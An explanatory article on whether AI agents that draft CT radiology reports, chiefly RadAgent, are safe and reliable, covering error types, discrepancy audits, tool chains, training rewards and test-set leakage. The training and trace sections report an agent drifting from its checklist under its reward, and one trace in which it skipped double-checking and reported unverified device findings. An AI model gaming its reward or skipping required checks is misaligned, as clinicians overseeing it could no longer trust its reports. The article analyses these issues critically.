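# Safety and reliability of AI agents that write diagnostic reports from CT scans

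## CT scans, radiology reports and the errors a report can contain

Computed tomography (CT) uses X-rays to produce a three-dimensional image of the inside of the body. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, examines the image and writes a report. The doctor who ordered the scan often acts on that report without studying the images. A *report generator* is software that writes the report from the scan. Some report generators are *agents*. In an agent, a language model chooses each step, calls separate programs (such as one that outlines organs or one that classifies disease), uses their output to continue, and determines when to stop. The result is usually a *draft report*, which a radiologist must check, edit and sign before it is final. To judge whether such a system is safe, readers need some idea of what can go wrong in a CT report, how much harm follows, and how often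 radiologists make errors in their own reports.

### What the scanner produces and what the report contains

During a scan, an X-ray tube circles the patient, and a computer turns the X-ray measurements into a stack of cross-sections called slices, which together form the *CT volume*. In the abdominal scans used in *Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection* (2026), each slice was 3 mm thick and began 2 mm past the start of the previous one. At that spacing, 45 cm of trunk gives about 225 slices.

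Every point in the volume has a density value in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Most soft organs lie within a few dozen units of each other, while dense bone can exceed 1,000. No screen can show that whole range in distinguishable greys, so the radiologist chooses a display window, which spreads one part of the scale from black to white and shows everything below it as black and everything above it as white. A typical soft-tissue window is centred on 40 and is 400 units wide, so it covers −160 to 240. In that window, aerated lung at roughly −800 and a faint nodule at −600 are both solid black, so the nodule can't be seen. The radiologist therefore views the same slices several times with different windows.

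The report has a fairly fixed structure. It opens with the clinical question, such as "sudden breathlessness, pulmonary embolism?" (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung). The findings follow, usually organ by organ, and then the impression, a short conclusion that answers the question and may recommend follow-up. The radiologist also compares the scan with any earlier ones, because a lung nodule that has been stable for years can look identical to one that appeared recently but call for different action.

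If a report does not mention the spleen, the referring doctor assumes that the spleen is normal. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), software for comparing reports on CT and chest X-ray, likewise treats disease as absent if the radiologist's report does not mention it. It does not penalise a generated report for leaving out a routine normal statement, since radiologists include or skip these by house style. But an omission does not show whether anyone checked the organ. *Study casts doubt on accuracy of outsourced reports* (Ward) describes emergency abdominal CT reports from a UK outsourcing service that often did not mention the spleen, kidneys, lymph nodes or bones.

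Some normal findings are essential to a report. When a doctor orders a CT scan of the lung arteries because of a suspected clot, "no pulmonary embolism" answers the doctor's question, and treatment depends on it. Corbière and colleagues grade its omission as critical, their highest tier. People who design such comparisons disagree on this. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), a scoring method for chest X-ray reports, excludes all normal findings because their wording varies so much between radiologists. This removes noise from the score, but it also means that a report is not penalized for omitting a normal finding that answers the clinical question.

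### Kinds of error

Researchers usually find errors by setting the generated text against a *reference report*, the one a radiologist wrote for the same scan. The main types, with an invented CT example of each, are these:

| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A finding in the reference report is missing from the generated one | The reference describes a 12 mm lung nodule; the draft has no nodule |
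| Unsupported finding | The generated report states an abnormality that the reference does not contain (often called a hallucination) | The draft adds gallstones |
| Reversed status | Abnormal becomes normal, or the other way round | "Free air in the abdomen" becomes "no free air" |
| Wrong side or location | The finding is right, the place is wrong | A stone in the left kidney moves to the right |
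| Wrong size or severity | The measurement or grade is wrong | A 57 mm aortic aneurysm becomes 47 mm |
| Wrong certainty | The wording is too firm or too hesitant | "Appendicitis" becomes "appendicitis cannot be excluded" |
| Wrong comparison | The change since an earlier scan is wrong | A liver metastasis that has grown is "unchanged" |

Other schemes categorize errors differently. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) sets out the six categories common in chest X-ray research, which include no separate category for certainty. One dataset used in the paper adds a seventh category for inarticulate wording. *RadCoT* has a category for contradictions between findings and impression, such as a liver cyst that appears in the findings but not in the impression. A checker can spot that kind of error without a reference report.

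The number of errors counted depends on the scheme used to classify them. If the reference report has "moderate pulmonary edema" and the draft has "no pulmonary edema", a reviewer could count an omission, a false negative statement, or both. Corbière and colleagues first pair statements about the same organ and abnormality, so they record a single status error.

A reference report is also only one radiologist's reading, so an "unsupported" finding may be a real one that the radiologist missed. A reader can miss a finding by never looking at the spot or by looking and dismissing it, and the report omits the finding in either case. *Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection* sorted the metastases that 56 readers missed on abdominal CT by how long each reader's gaze had rested near them, with two seconds as the main dividing line.

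### Why counting errors is not enough

Take an invented reference report for a patient with sudden breathlessness:

> *Embolus in the right lower lobe artery. Small left pleural effusion. Calcified 3 mm nodule in the apical segment of the right upper lobe. Degenerative changes in the thoracic spine. Impression: acute pulmonary embolism.*

Two generators each produce a draft.

> **Draft A.** *Embolus in the right lower lobe artery. Tiny left pleural effusion. Calcified 4 mm nodule in the posterior segment of the right upper lobe. Impression: acute pulmonary embolism.*

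> **Draft B.** *No embolus in the pulmonary arteries. Small left pleural effusion. Calcified 3 mm nodule in the apical segment of the right upper lobe. Degenerative changes in the thoracic spine. Impression: no pulmonary embolism.*

Draft A differs from the reference on the amount of fluid around the lung (the effusion) and the nodule's size and segment, and it leaves out the spine. None of these four differences would change the patient's care. Draft B gets only one finding wrong, but a doctor who believed it might withhold treatment for a potentially fatal clot.

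A *clinically significant error* is one that would change treatment, work-up or follow-up. Baharoon and colleagues use this idea to weight chest X-ray findings: 1 for an urgent finding, 0.5 for one that needs non-urgent action, 0.25 for one worth recording that needs no action, and 0 for expected or benign changes. They count size errors only above a threshold, which is a difference of more than 2 mm for nodules under 6 mm. Under these rules, Draft A's four errors would carry no penalty. The weights also depend on the patient. For example, calcium in the wall of the aorta is expected at age 75 but may need attention at 25.

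Radiologists do not apply such rules uniformly, and they may count fewer errors as significant than researchers do. Corbière and colleagues had a language model write three altered versions of each of 100 chest and abdominal CT reports, with up to seven errors per version, all meant to be clinically significant. Two radiologists compared every version with the original without knowing what the model had changed. In 600 readings, they logged 1,582 errors and called only 29% of them significant. Papers also define "critical" differently. Corbière and colleagues use it for errors that concern a life-threatening finding or an equally urgent question, whereas *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) uses it for reports that contradict themselves. Because definitions vary, any figure for "significant errors" should be reported with the definition used.

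### Draft, second check or unreviewed report

The harm an error causes depends on who sees the text next. A hospital can use the software to draft a report that a radiologist edits, to provide a second check after a radiologist has read the scan alone, or to issue a report without a doctor's review.

Second checks on CT scans are in routine use, mostly with software that looks for one condition and doesn't write a report. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* describes one such program, which Medica, a UK company that reads scans remotely for hospitals, has used to look for bleeding on head CT. Lowe, in *‘Second set of eyes’ can save patients’ lives*, reports on doctors at a US hospital who use AI when they analyse CT scans. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers a practice that uses software for pulmonary embolism. Radiologists there reported a clot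 in 84.1% of the scans the software flagged and no clot in 97.2% of those it cleared. These are rates of agreement, so they don't show who was right when the radiologist and the software differed. The check is also no longer independent if the alert arrives before the radiologist has finished reading the scan.

A liver trial gives a better idea of how many missed lesions an AI program can help find. *AI safety net catches missed liver tumors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in which a program called LiON acted as an additional reader for 10,333 patients having contrast-enhanced CT. It led to the discovery of 51 overlooked liver lesions, 15 of them malignant, and doctors amended 37 reports. The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients lived longer or how much time and attention the false alarms took.

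Drafting from the CT volume is at an earlier stage. Aidoc has tested a drafting product, First Read, with radiologists, but it is still investigational, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). In July 2026, HOPPR began offering development teams a model that writes descriptive text from chest CT, according to Imaging Technology News' *New AI Model for Chest CT Exams Now Available from HOPPR* (2026).

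It is unclear whether any CT service already issues reports that no doctor has reviewed, and the evidence for doing so is thin. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies, 11 of them on CT, including CT angiography and combined PET/CT. They classed 66 studies as "autonomous generation", meaning only that the software produced its text before a human evaluated it. They judged no study to be at low risk of bias and concluded that the evidence does not justify replacing clinicians.

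### How often radiologists' own CT reports are wrong

Radiologists also make errors, so none of these uses should require perfection. The usual way to measure these errors is to have a second radiologist check the first one's report and grade the differences, called discrepancies. The result depends heavily on who checks whom.

The lowest discrepancy rate comes from consultants (fully qualified specialists) who checked each other's reports. *Improving the quality and safety of radiology reporting* (Connor, Graham and colleagues, 2023) followed one UK department for five years. Seventeen consultants took part, and they found significant discrepancies in 1.2% of the 2,951 acute weekend CT scans they read a second time. For acute abdominal CT, the Royal College of Radiologists cites a 2017 UK study that found major discrepancies in 3.1% of consultants' reports and 4.6% of trainees'.

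Rates are higher where doctors in training write many of the first versions at night. Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks*, compared 7,209 on-call CT reports from a German university hospital with the versions a senior radiologist corrected the next working day. Residents wrote 69% of the on-call reports. The senior radiologist changed 17%, and in 6% of all reports the change was clinically important. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* reports almost the same rates for 1,250 CT scans, with discrepancies in 14% and serious discrepancies in 6%. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, which covers both CT and MRI, 5.6% of 993 examinations had a discrepancy that would change the patient's management.

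In a recent test by Aidoc, independent subspecialists found discrepancies likely to be clinically important in 4.4% of CT reports written without AI drafts and 2.4% of those written with them, Imaging Technology News reported. The subspecialists did not know which reports had started from a draft. The results are preliminary, and Aidoc was testing its own product.

Routine checking probably misses some errors, since the second reader often sees the first report and may be inclined to agree. In *“Concordance” Revisited*, blinded specialists reassessed 119 abdominal and pelvic CT reports by residents that had already been judged concordant with the final reading. Abdominal radiologists scored 18% of them 3 or 4 on the study's discrepancy scale, and emergency physicians gave 31% those scores. Many disagreements, however, have no consequence. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,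 a systematic review* includes three studies of trauma CT in which 26–37% of first readings were discordant, but in one of them the second reading changed the care of only 2.3% of patients.

Radiologists can make errors in a small share of all reports and still miss a large share of cases of a particular condition. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency head CT examinations, 176 of them with bleeding inside the skull. The programs flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, eight of which the second radiologist had also missed. Those 24 misses were 0.6% of all examinations but 14% of the bleeds.

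Radiologists may give different advice even when they see the same thing. In *Application of computer‐aided detection for NCCN‐based follow‐up recommendation in subsolid nodules*, five readers assessed 60 cases of partly transparent lung nodules on CT, and 39% of the paired readings led to different follow-up recommendations. *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic* compared 243 chest CT reports with an expert review. Follow-up advice was wrong or missing in 24 reports, only four of which had missed the nodule.

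Most of these audits found significant errors in roughly 1% to 6% of radiologists' CT reports, depending on seniority, body region and method. That range is a poor benchmark for a generator scored finding by finding. An auditor marks a report when something in it needs correcting, while a comparison with a reference report counts every difference, including many that would also appear between two competent radiologists' independent reports. A fair comparison would assess human and generated reports by the same procedure.

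The evidence a hospital needs also depends on how it uses the AI. If the AI writes a draft, the hospital needs to know the error rate of the report the radiologist finally signs. That rate depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it. If the AI serves as a second check, it has to find enough of the radiologist's real misses to justify its false alarms. If no doctor reviews the report, nobody will catch one like Draft B, so the AI's text would have to be as safe as a consultant's, including for rare and dangerous findings and at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. What has to be shown, and by what kind of study, before an AI-written CT report is fit for each of these uses?

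## How a tool-using report generator works and where its errors arise

A report generator's design gives some evidence about its safety before anyone tests it on patients' scans. The design determines which parts of the scan can influence the text, where a finding can be lost, and whether a later step could recover it. RadAgent, an agent for chest CT from ETH Zurich and other institutions, is a good case because its developers published its instructions, tools and example traces (stored records of its steps). RadAgent builds on an older design that produces a report from a scan in one step.

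### One-step generators

In a one-step generator, an image encoder converts the scan into lists of numbers, a projector converts those numbers into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the report word by word. According to *Integrating clinical indications and patient demographics for multilabel abnormality classification*, CT2Rep was the first system to generate reports end to end from CT volumes.

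RadAgent relies on a later system, CT-Chat. *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* (Hamamci, Er and colleagues, 2024) describes its training on CT-RATE, a public collection of 25,692 chest CT scans taken without contrast dye at one hospital in Istanbul. The software first rescales each scan and crops or pads it to a 36 cm cube. The encoder, CT-CLIP, divides this cube into 13,824 smaller cubes, each 15 mm on a side. A 4 mm nodule fills about 1% of one of these smaller cubes. The projector condenses the encoder's output into 256 units, and the language model, a version of Llama 3.1, writes the report from those.

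CT-CLIP learned from pairs of scans and reports. Training made the numbers representing each scan more similar to those for its own report and less similar to those for other reports. The encoder therefore learned to preserve what radiologists at that hospital wrote about, and may not preserve much else. Hamamci and colleagues then froze the encoder while they trained the projector and adapted the language model.

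Later steps cannot recover a nodule that the encoder loses. If the encoder preserves the nodule but the language model leaves it out of the report, a direct question about nodules may still bring it up. The language model can also produce plausible findings without a scan. Hamamci and colleagues added an instruction to CT-Chat to stop it from inventing diseases when the scan is missing.

### One scan's path through RadAgent

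Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026), in *RadAgent*, put a second language model in charge of CT-Chat and several other tools. This model, Qwen3-14B, has 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and works only with text. It never receives the scan, so all its information about the patient comes from the tools' output. One of the published traces runs as follows:

1. The agent calls CT-Chat, which drafts a report. The draft lists minimal emphysema (damaged air spaces) and millimetre-sized nodules in both lungs.
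2. The agent calls a classifier, which returns a probability for each of 18 chest abnormalities. Lung nodule gets 0.43 and the label "negative".
3. The agent works through a checklist and sends CT-Chat a question about each item. The answers are negative for major abnormalities but positive for medical devices.
4. Along the way, the agent updates a scratchpad, which is a running list of findings.
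5. When it has covered the checklist, the agent condenses the scratchpad into a one-paragraph report.

The checklist has nine categories: airways; lung tissue; the lining of the lungs; the heart; the large vessels and the space between the lungs; the diaphragm and upper abdomen; the spine and ribs; the chest wall, breasts and armpits; and devices such as catheters and pacemakers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first version, and a radiologist corrected it. Roschewitz and colleagues kept the checklist short so the agent could learn the details of the procedure in training.

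The finished report in this trace still includes the nodules, although the classifier had labelled them negative. The agent is supposed to settle contradictions by majority agreement among the tools, but the published trace is abridged and does not show how the agent settled this one. The report ends: "Devices like catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, or surgical clips were present." That wording comes almost unchanged from the checklist and doesn't identify the device or its position, so a doctor could not check or use it.

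The agent can also lose findings in the scratchpad. It is instructed to summarise only the latest version of the list, so if it drops a nodule while adding an answer about the spine, the nodule will be missing from the report, even though it still appears earlier in the trace.

RadAgent has ten tools:

| Purpose | Tools | What they run on |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the whole scan | Report drafting; question answering | CT-Chat |
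| Probabilities | Classifier for 18 abnormalities | A fine-tuned version of CT-CLIP |
| Segmentation (outlining) | Organs; fluid around the lungs or heart | TotalSegmentator |
| Slice choice | Slice with the largest outlined area; several slices through an outlined area; evenly spaced slices from the whole scan | Fixed rules |
| Display window | Presets for lung, bone, abdomen and the space between the lungs | Fixed rules |
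| Text from single slices | Question answering on 2D images | Gemma 3, a general vision-language model with 27 billion parameters |

The classifier's 18 labels include lung nodule, pleural effusion and enlarged lymph nodes, but not pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) or fractures. The checklist covers both missing findings, so the agent has to rely on CT-Chat's answers or on Gemma's reading of a few slices to check for them.

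### Agents with a preset plan

RadAgent chooses its next step during the examination, whereas other CT agents follow a plan their developers wrote in advance. *CT-Agent* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the chest into ten regions and assigns one fixed question to each. To produce a report, a language model sends the scan to ten tools in parallel, one per region. All ten run on the same vision-language model, with a small set of extra weights for each region. The system then searches 20,000 past cases for the three most similar to the ten answers, and the language model writes the report with those examples in its prompt.

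This plan covers every region every time, which makes it easier to test than an agent that can skip a region. But the ten tools share one frozen image encoder, so a weakness in the encoder may affect all of them. Mao and colleagues added the past reports to improve fluency and accuracy, but those reports describe other patients, so a detail from one could end up in the new report. If one regional answer is wrong, the search may also return cases that resemble the wrong answer.

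CTPA-Agent writes reports from CT pulmonary angiograms, which are contrast-enhanced scans for clots in the lung arteries. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, a classifier first checks for 32 abnormalities, a vision-language model then answers preset questions about each region, and a separate language model rewrites the results as a report. *Vision-language model for report generation and outcome prediction in CT pulmonary angiogram* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs for the classifier of 0.788, 0.754 and 0.710 on three data sources. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen scan with the abnormality above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At these values the classifier makes many errors, which end up in the report unless the later steps correct them.

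### What the training rewards

Roschewitz and colleagues trained RadAgent's language model by reinforcement learning. For each training scan, the agent makes eight attempts at the report, a program scores them, and training makes the behaviour in attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Training changes only the model that directs the tools, so the agent can learn to send CT-Chat better questions but cannot improve CT-Chat's encoder.

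The score, called the reward, has two versions. The first applies for 90 training steps and the second for the remaining 60:

> Early reward = quality + 0.5 × variety + 0.5 × coherence + 0.1 × success
>
> Late reward = quality + 0.2 × variety + 0.2 × coherence + 0.1 × success + 0.2 × judge

*Quality* measures how well the report matches the radiologist's reference report. It is the sum of two F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported findings that are correct) with recall (the share of reference findings that the report includes). The first score covers the 18 abnormalities, and Roschewitz and colleagues also use it to test the finished system. The second covers all abnormal findings, which a language model extracts and matches. A match earns half credit if the disease is right but a detail such as its location is wrong.

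The other terms measure how the agent uses its tools. *Variety* is the share of the ten tools that the agent calls at least once. *Coherence* is the share of calls whose output feeds the report or a later call, and *success* is the share that run without an error. *Judge* is another language model's grade of how well the agent followed the checklist and how sensibly it ordered its calls.

Roschewitz and colleagues introduced the judge's grades only after step 90 because two other training runs had gone worse. In the run without the grades, the agent stopped following the checklist and made less coherent calls. When the grades were used from the start, the agent followed the checklist but wrote worse reports, because the judge penalised the varied early attempts from which it could have learned.

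These results affect how far an orderly trace can be trusted. RadAgent follows its checklist at least partly because it was rewarded for doing so in training, and a well-ordered series of questions doesn't show that the answers came from the image. The quality score also doesn't account for urgency. Missing a tumour lowers the score for all abnormal findings as much as missing a patch of old scarring.

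After training, the agent commonly gets a draft from CT-Chat, runs the classifier and then asks CT-Chat repeated questions. The late reward gives it little reason to use more tools, since using all ten instead of three would add only 0.14, while quality can add up to 2.

### When the checker shares the drafter's errors

The agent's usual routine has an obvious problem, because CT-Chat writes the draft and then answers most of the questions meant to check it. How much this matters depends on how often the check fails on the same findings as the draft. Suppose that 100 scans each contain one important finding, and that drafter and checker each miss 30 of them. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any pair of tools:

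| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Findings the drafter misses | 30 | 30 |
| Of those, the checker also misses | 9 | 24 |
| Of those, the checker catches | 21 | 6 |
| Correct draft findings the checker fails to confirm | 21 | 6 |
| All findings the checker misses | 30 | 30 |

If the drafter omits 30 of 100 findings and the checker's errors are independent of the drafter's, the checker misses 30% of those omissions, and 9% of all findings are missed by both. If the checker instead misses 80% of the omissions, 24% of all findings are missed by both, and the checker catches only 6 of the 30 omissions. A hospital that tested the checker alone would measure a 30% miss rate in both cases, so that test can't show how often the two miss the same findings.

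The benefit also depends on what the agent does when the tools disagree. If the tools' errors are independent, an agent that keeps every finding from either tool misses 9 findings, but it also keeps both tools' unsupported findings. An agent that keeps only the findings on which both tools agree misses 51, far more than the draft alone misses.

RadAgent's classifier is only partly independent of CT-Chat, because both use CT-CLIP's image encoder. Hamamci and colleagues made the classifier by training CT-CLIP further on the 18 abnormalities, while CT-Chat uses the original version. They conclude that the further training barely changed the encoder, because both versions do about equally well at finding similar scans. The evidence is indirect, since two encoders can get the same score and still fail on different patients. The classifier also bypasses CT-Chat's projector and language model, so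 it can catch a finding that those components lost. But when the draft, the classifier and CT-Chat's answers all agree, the majority rule counts three votes that come largely from one reading of the image.

The classifier's vote is also unreliable for some findings. In tests on CT-RATE, at the cut-offs Hamamci and colleagues chose, it missed 14% of pleural effusions but 46% of lung nodules, and it wrongly flagged nodules in 31% of scans without them. About 45% of CT-RATE scans contain a nodule, and at these error rates a negative result lowers the probability of one only to about 35%.

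CT-Chat's answers may depend even less on the scan. Hamamci and colleagues tested it with and without the image, using another language model to grade the clinical accuracy of its output from 0 to 10. Removing the image lowered the score for reports from 5.7 to 2.1, but the score for short answers only from 7.2 to 6.9. CT-Chat could evidently get most of its short-answer score from the wording of the question and from what is usual in chest CT. This is a poor sign for RadAgent, which uses CT-Chat to check a draft against the image, although the result may not apply exactly because RadAgent's questions differ from those in the test.

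The overlap is not complete, however. RadAgent's reports scored higher than CT-Chat's own, and Roschewitz and colleagues attribute most of the gain to findings that CT-Chat often missed. One plausible explanation is that CT-Chat's encoder preserves some findings that its language model leaves out of a full report but mentions when asked about them specifically.

A checker with a different encoder would probably help, but a separate program can still share the generator's training data. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) describes three generators, CT2Rep, CT-Chat and EXACT-CHAT, that all learned from CT-RATE, so they may have picked up the same gaps from the same hospital's reports. *CT-Navigator* (2026) describes a more distinct alternative that has no special 3D encoder. It uses a general model that can interpret 2D images, moving from the whole scan to single slices and calling tools where needed.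 Its developers tested it on questions about CT scans, so its value as a checker of draft reports is still unknown.

### How one tool's error becomes another tool's evidence

Errors can also travel along a chain of tools. Take an invented patient who has collapsed lung tissue at the base of the left lung but no fluid around it:

1. The segmentation tool mistakes the collapsed tissue for fluid and outlines it.
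2. The slice tool picks the slice with the largest outlined area, which is where the mistake is biggest.
3. The agent sends that slice to Gemma and asks how large the left pleural effusion is.
4. Gemma accepts the premise and answers "moderate".
5. The agent adds "moderate left pleural effusion" to the scratchpad, and the sentence goes into the report.

The slice tool worked as its developers intended. In the trace, two tools appear to agree, but Gemma's answer depended on the slice and the question that the first error produced. The opposite mistake, in which the segmentation tool misses real fluid, is harder to notice. The tool produces no outline, so the slice tool has nothing to select, and the agent may record that there is no effusion.

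Some systems pass the error on even more directly. The system in *A SAM2 and VLM-Based Automatic Radiological Reporting System for Pneumothorax Detection* marks the suspected pneumothorax on the CT slice and gives the marked image to a vision-language model, so a wrong outline becomes part of the image the model describes.

In another trace from Roschewitz and colleagues, the agent tried to check for medical devices, but CT-Chat replied, "Please provide the CT volume." This reply resembles the safeguard against missing scans, but the agent had already used CT-Chat on the same scan. The agent then extracted five slices, about 50 slices apart, and sent them to Gemma. Gemma described several central venous catheters, a surgical clip and a possible pacemaker lead, and the agent included all of them in the report.

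The agent completed the checklist, which Roschewitz and colleagues present as successful recovery from an error, but the trace gives no reason to believe the answer. Five slices leave out most of the chest, and the published steps include no call to the windowing tool. Without windowing, most soft tissues look almost the same grey. Roschewitz and colleagues do not show the radiologist's report beside the trace, so readers can't tell whether the devices were there. The agent also put Gemma's answer straight into the report, although its instructions were to double-check findings with several tools.

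Chains can also add useful information. CT-Chat's reports became more accurate when Hamamci and colleagues gave it the location and size of each nodule from a segmentation program. Through training, RadAgent has mostly stopped using such chains. This reduces the risk of errors from a bad outline, but it also means RadAgent makes little use of TotalSegmentator and Gemma, the only image-reading tools in the set that do not use CT-CLIP.

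A radiologist can use a trace to catch some of these errors, mainly false positives. In *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) propose a design that would let a radiologist follow each important positive finding back to a measurement or an outline on the image. They acknowledge that a normal statement often has nothing comparable to link to. The radiologist has to look at the scan again to verify "no pleural effusion", for example.

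### Variation, updates and a frozen workflow

RadAgent can produce different reports from the same scan. Its language model runs at a temperature of 1.0, so it draws each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated. At a temperature of 0, which Gemma uses, a model always picks the most probable word. One different word early on can lead RadAgent to ask a different question, use a different tool and eventually report a different finding. If the agent reports a faint nodule in 60% of its runs on a scan, two runs will disagree about it 48% of the time.

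Roschewitz and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals for their results by bootstrapping, which resamples the test cases. These intervals show how much the score depends on the choice of patients, not how much one patient's report changes from run to run. Any experiment that compares two runs on one scan, including the hint test covered later, has to allow for run-to-run variation.

Updating the tools can also change the agent's reports. The agent learned to work with particular versions, and Roschewitz and colleagues warn that its strategy may no longer be the best one when the tools change. If a new classifier were more accurate but gave lower probabilities for the same disease, an agent trained on the old numbers could dismiss real findings. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest repeating the training after any substantial change. Kazemzadeh and Naderi also recommend that hospitals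 track the version of every model, prompt, template and processing rule, since any of them can alter the report.

Roschewitz and colleagues also suggest turning the learned sequence into a fixed workflow. The software would always request a draft, run the classifier and then ask CT-Chat a set list of questions. This would need less computing power and give regulators and clinical researchers a stable system to assess. It would also make RadAgent much more like CT-Agent, except that its plan would come from training.

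A fixed sequence of tool calls would remove only part of the variation, because the language model could still word the report differently each time unless the developers also lowered its temperature. The software also couldn't try another tool when one failed. Fixing the sequence that RadAgent now tends to use would make its dependence on CT-CLIP permanent. A better fixed workflow might require at least one check by a tool with a different encoder, even if that check added little to the training reward.

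### What the design cannot settle

Analyzing a system's design is most reliable when it shows that the system lacks the information for a task. CT-Chat and the classifier were trained on scans without contrast dye, on which most clots in the lung arteries are invisible, and the classifier has no label for them. This is enough to conclude, without a trial, that RadAgent is unsuitable for patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism. For most other findings, the design shows how an error could happen but not how often it does.

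Several of the missing numbers would be easy to obtain. Researchers could measure the overlap between drafter and checker by taking the findings that CT-Chat's drafts missed and counting how many its answers and the classifier also missed. They could give the agent deliberately wrong outlines and count the false sentences that reach the report, or run the same scans ten times and compare the results. They could also replace the question-answering tool with one that uses a different encoder, retrain the agent, and see whether it omits fewer findings.

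Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend that developers validate each component separately. That would expose a poor segmentation tool or a weak classifier, but not how their errors combine. The complete system therefore also needs testing, with the tool versions and settings the hospital will use.

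## Tests on held-out scans

Researchers test a complete system on a *held-out set*, scans that its developers kept out of training, and compare its reports with the ones radiologists wrote. In chest CT research, they usually check the reports for 18 abnormalities and give a score from 0 to 100. RadAgent beat CT-Chat on this test, but both scored low, and newer systems score far higher. The score leaves out much of what a doctor needs from a report.

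### Why the test patients must be new

Developers use a *training set* to adjust the model, a *validation set* to make choices such as when to stop training, and a *test set* to measure the finished system. The test set becomes less independent each time someone changes the system after looking at the test results. An internal test set comes from the hospital that supplied the training scans. An external test set comes from a different hospital, and testing on it is called *external validation*.

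The training and test sets must not share patients. Two scans of one person show the same ribs, old scars and implants, and their reports often have similar wording. A program that recognises the person can repeat the earlier report without finding the disease. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) compares this anatomy to a biometric signature. It also warns against splitting scans only by date, since the same patient may come back after the cut-off.

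*Leakage* occurs when information about the test cases reaches the training set, and it inflates the test score. Suppose a program is right 60% of the time for new patients and 95% of the time for patients it saw in training. If 40% of the test patients were also in the training set, the program scores 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 95 = 74% on the test. At a hospital where all the patients are new, it would still be right only 60% of the time.

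Leakage can have large effects. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) describes an experiment that divided brain MRI slices at random, so slices from one person fell into both the training and test sets. This inflated the test accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55%. The mistake is also easy to make with public data. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced 201 test images in a brain-tumour MRI collection back to their patients, and 192 of them had another slice from the same patient in the training set. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites a review that found none of 415 imaging studies good enough for clinical use. Duplicated patients and inadequate external validation were among the most common problems.

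A scanner's software can compute several volumes from one CT examination, such as a sharp one for the lungs and a smooth one for soft tissue, and all of them share one report. A random split by volume would put volumes from the same examination, with the same report, in both the training and test sets.

An agent's test scans must also be new to every tool it uses. Roschewitz and colleagues set aside 1,000 scans for validation from the official training set of CT-RATE, the Istanbul collection, and kept them out of RadAgent's reinforcement learning. But Hamamci and colleagues had already trained RadAgent's main tools, CT-Chat and its encoder, on that training set. RadAgent's results on the official test set are therefore better evidence than its results on those 1,000 scans.

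### The scans in CT-RATE and RadChestCT

Most published scores for chest CT generators come from CT-RATE, which has 25,692 non-contrast scans from 21,304 patients at one centre. The official split puts 20,000 patients in the training set and 1,304 in the test set, which some papers call the validation set. The test set has 1,564 scans and 3,039 volumes. According to *NV-Reason-CT*, a corrected version leaves out 37 volumes that don't show the chest, most of them head scans. Researchers test on 3,039 volumes, 3,002 volumes or 1,564 scans, so differences of a point or two between papers mean little.

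RadChestCT comes from Duke University Health System in the United States. The full collection has 36,316 chest CT volumes, also without contrast, from roughly 20,000 patients, but only 3,632 of the volumes are public. The public part includes abnormality labels taken from Duke's reports but not the reports themselves. Researchers can therefore use it to check whether a generator names the right abnormalities, but not whether it gives the right measurements or advice.

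### How a report becomes a score

Hamamci and colleagues released CT-RATE with a text classifier based on the language model RadBERT. The classifier uses only the text of a report, not the scan, to give a probability for each of 18 abnormalities, including lung nodule, emphysema, pleural effusion, enlarged heart, hiatal hernia and calcium in the coronary arteries. A probability above 0.5 usually counts as "present". Researchers compare the labels for the AI's report with the labels for the radiologist's report. They can take the latter from the dataset or produce them with the same classifier, as in *Resolution Meets Reduction* (2026).

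For each abnormality, the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here is an invented test on 100 scans with only two abnormalities:

| | Lung nodule | Pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with the finding | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Drafts that report it | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Drafts that report it correctly | 30 | 1 | 31 |
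| Precision | 75% | 20% | 69% |
| Recall | 60% | 10% | 52% |
| F1 | 67 | 13 | 59 |

*Macro-F1* is the average of the separate F1 scores, (67 + 13) ÷ 2 = 40. *Micro-F1*, calculated from the pooled counts, is 59. The generator is nearly useless for pericardial effusion, but micro-F1 barely reflects this because nodules are much more common. Macro-F1 gives each abnormality the same weight, however rare or harmless it is.

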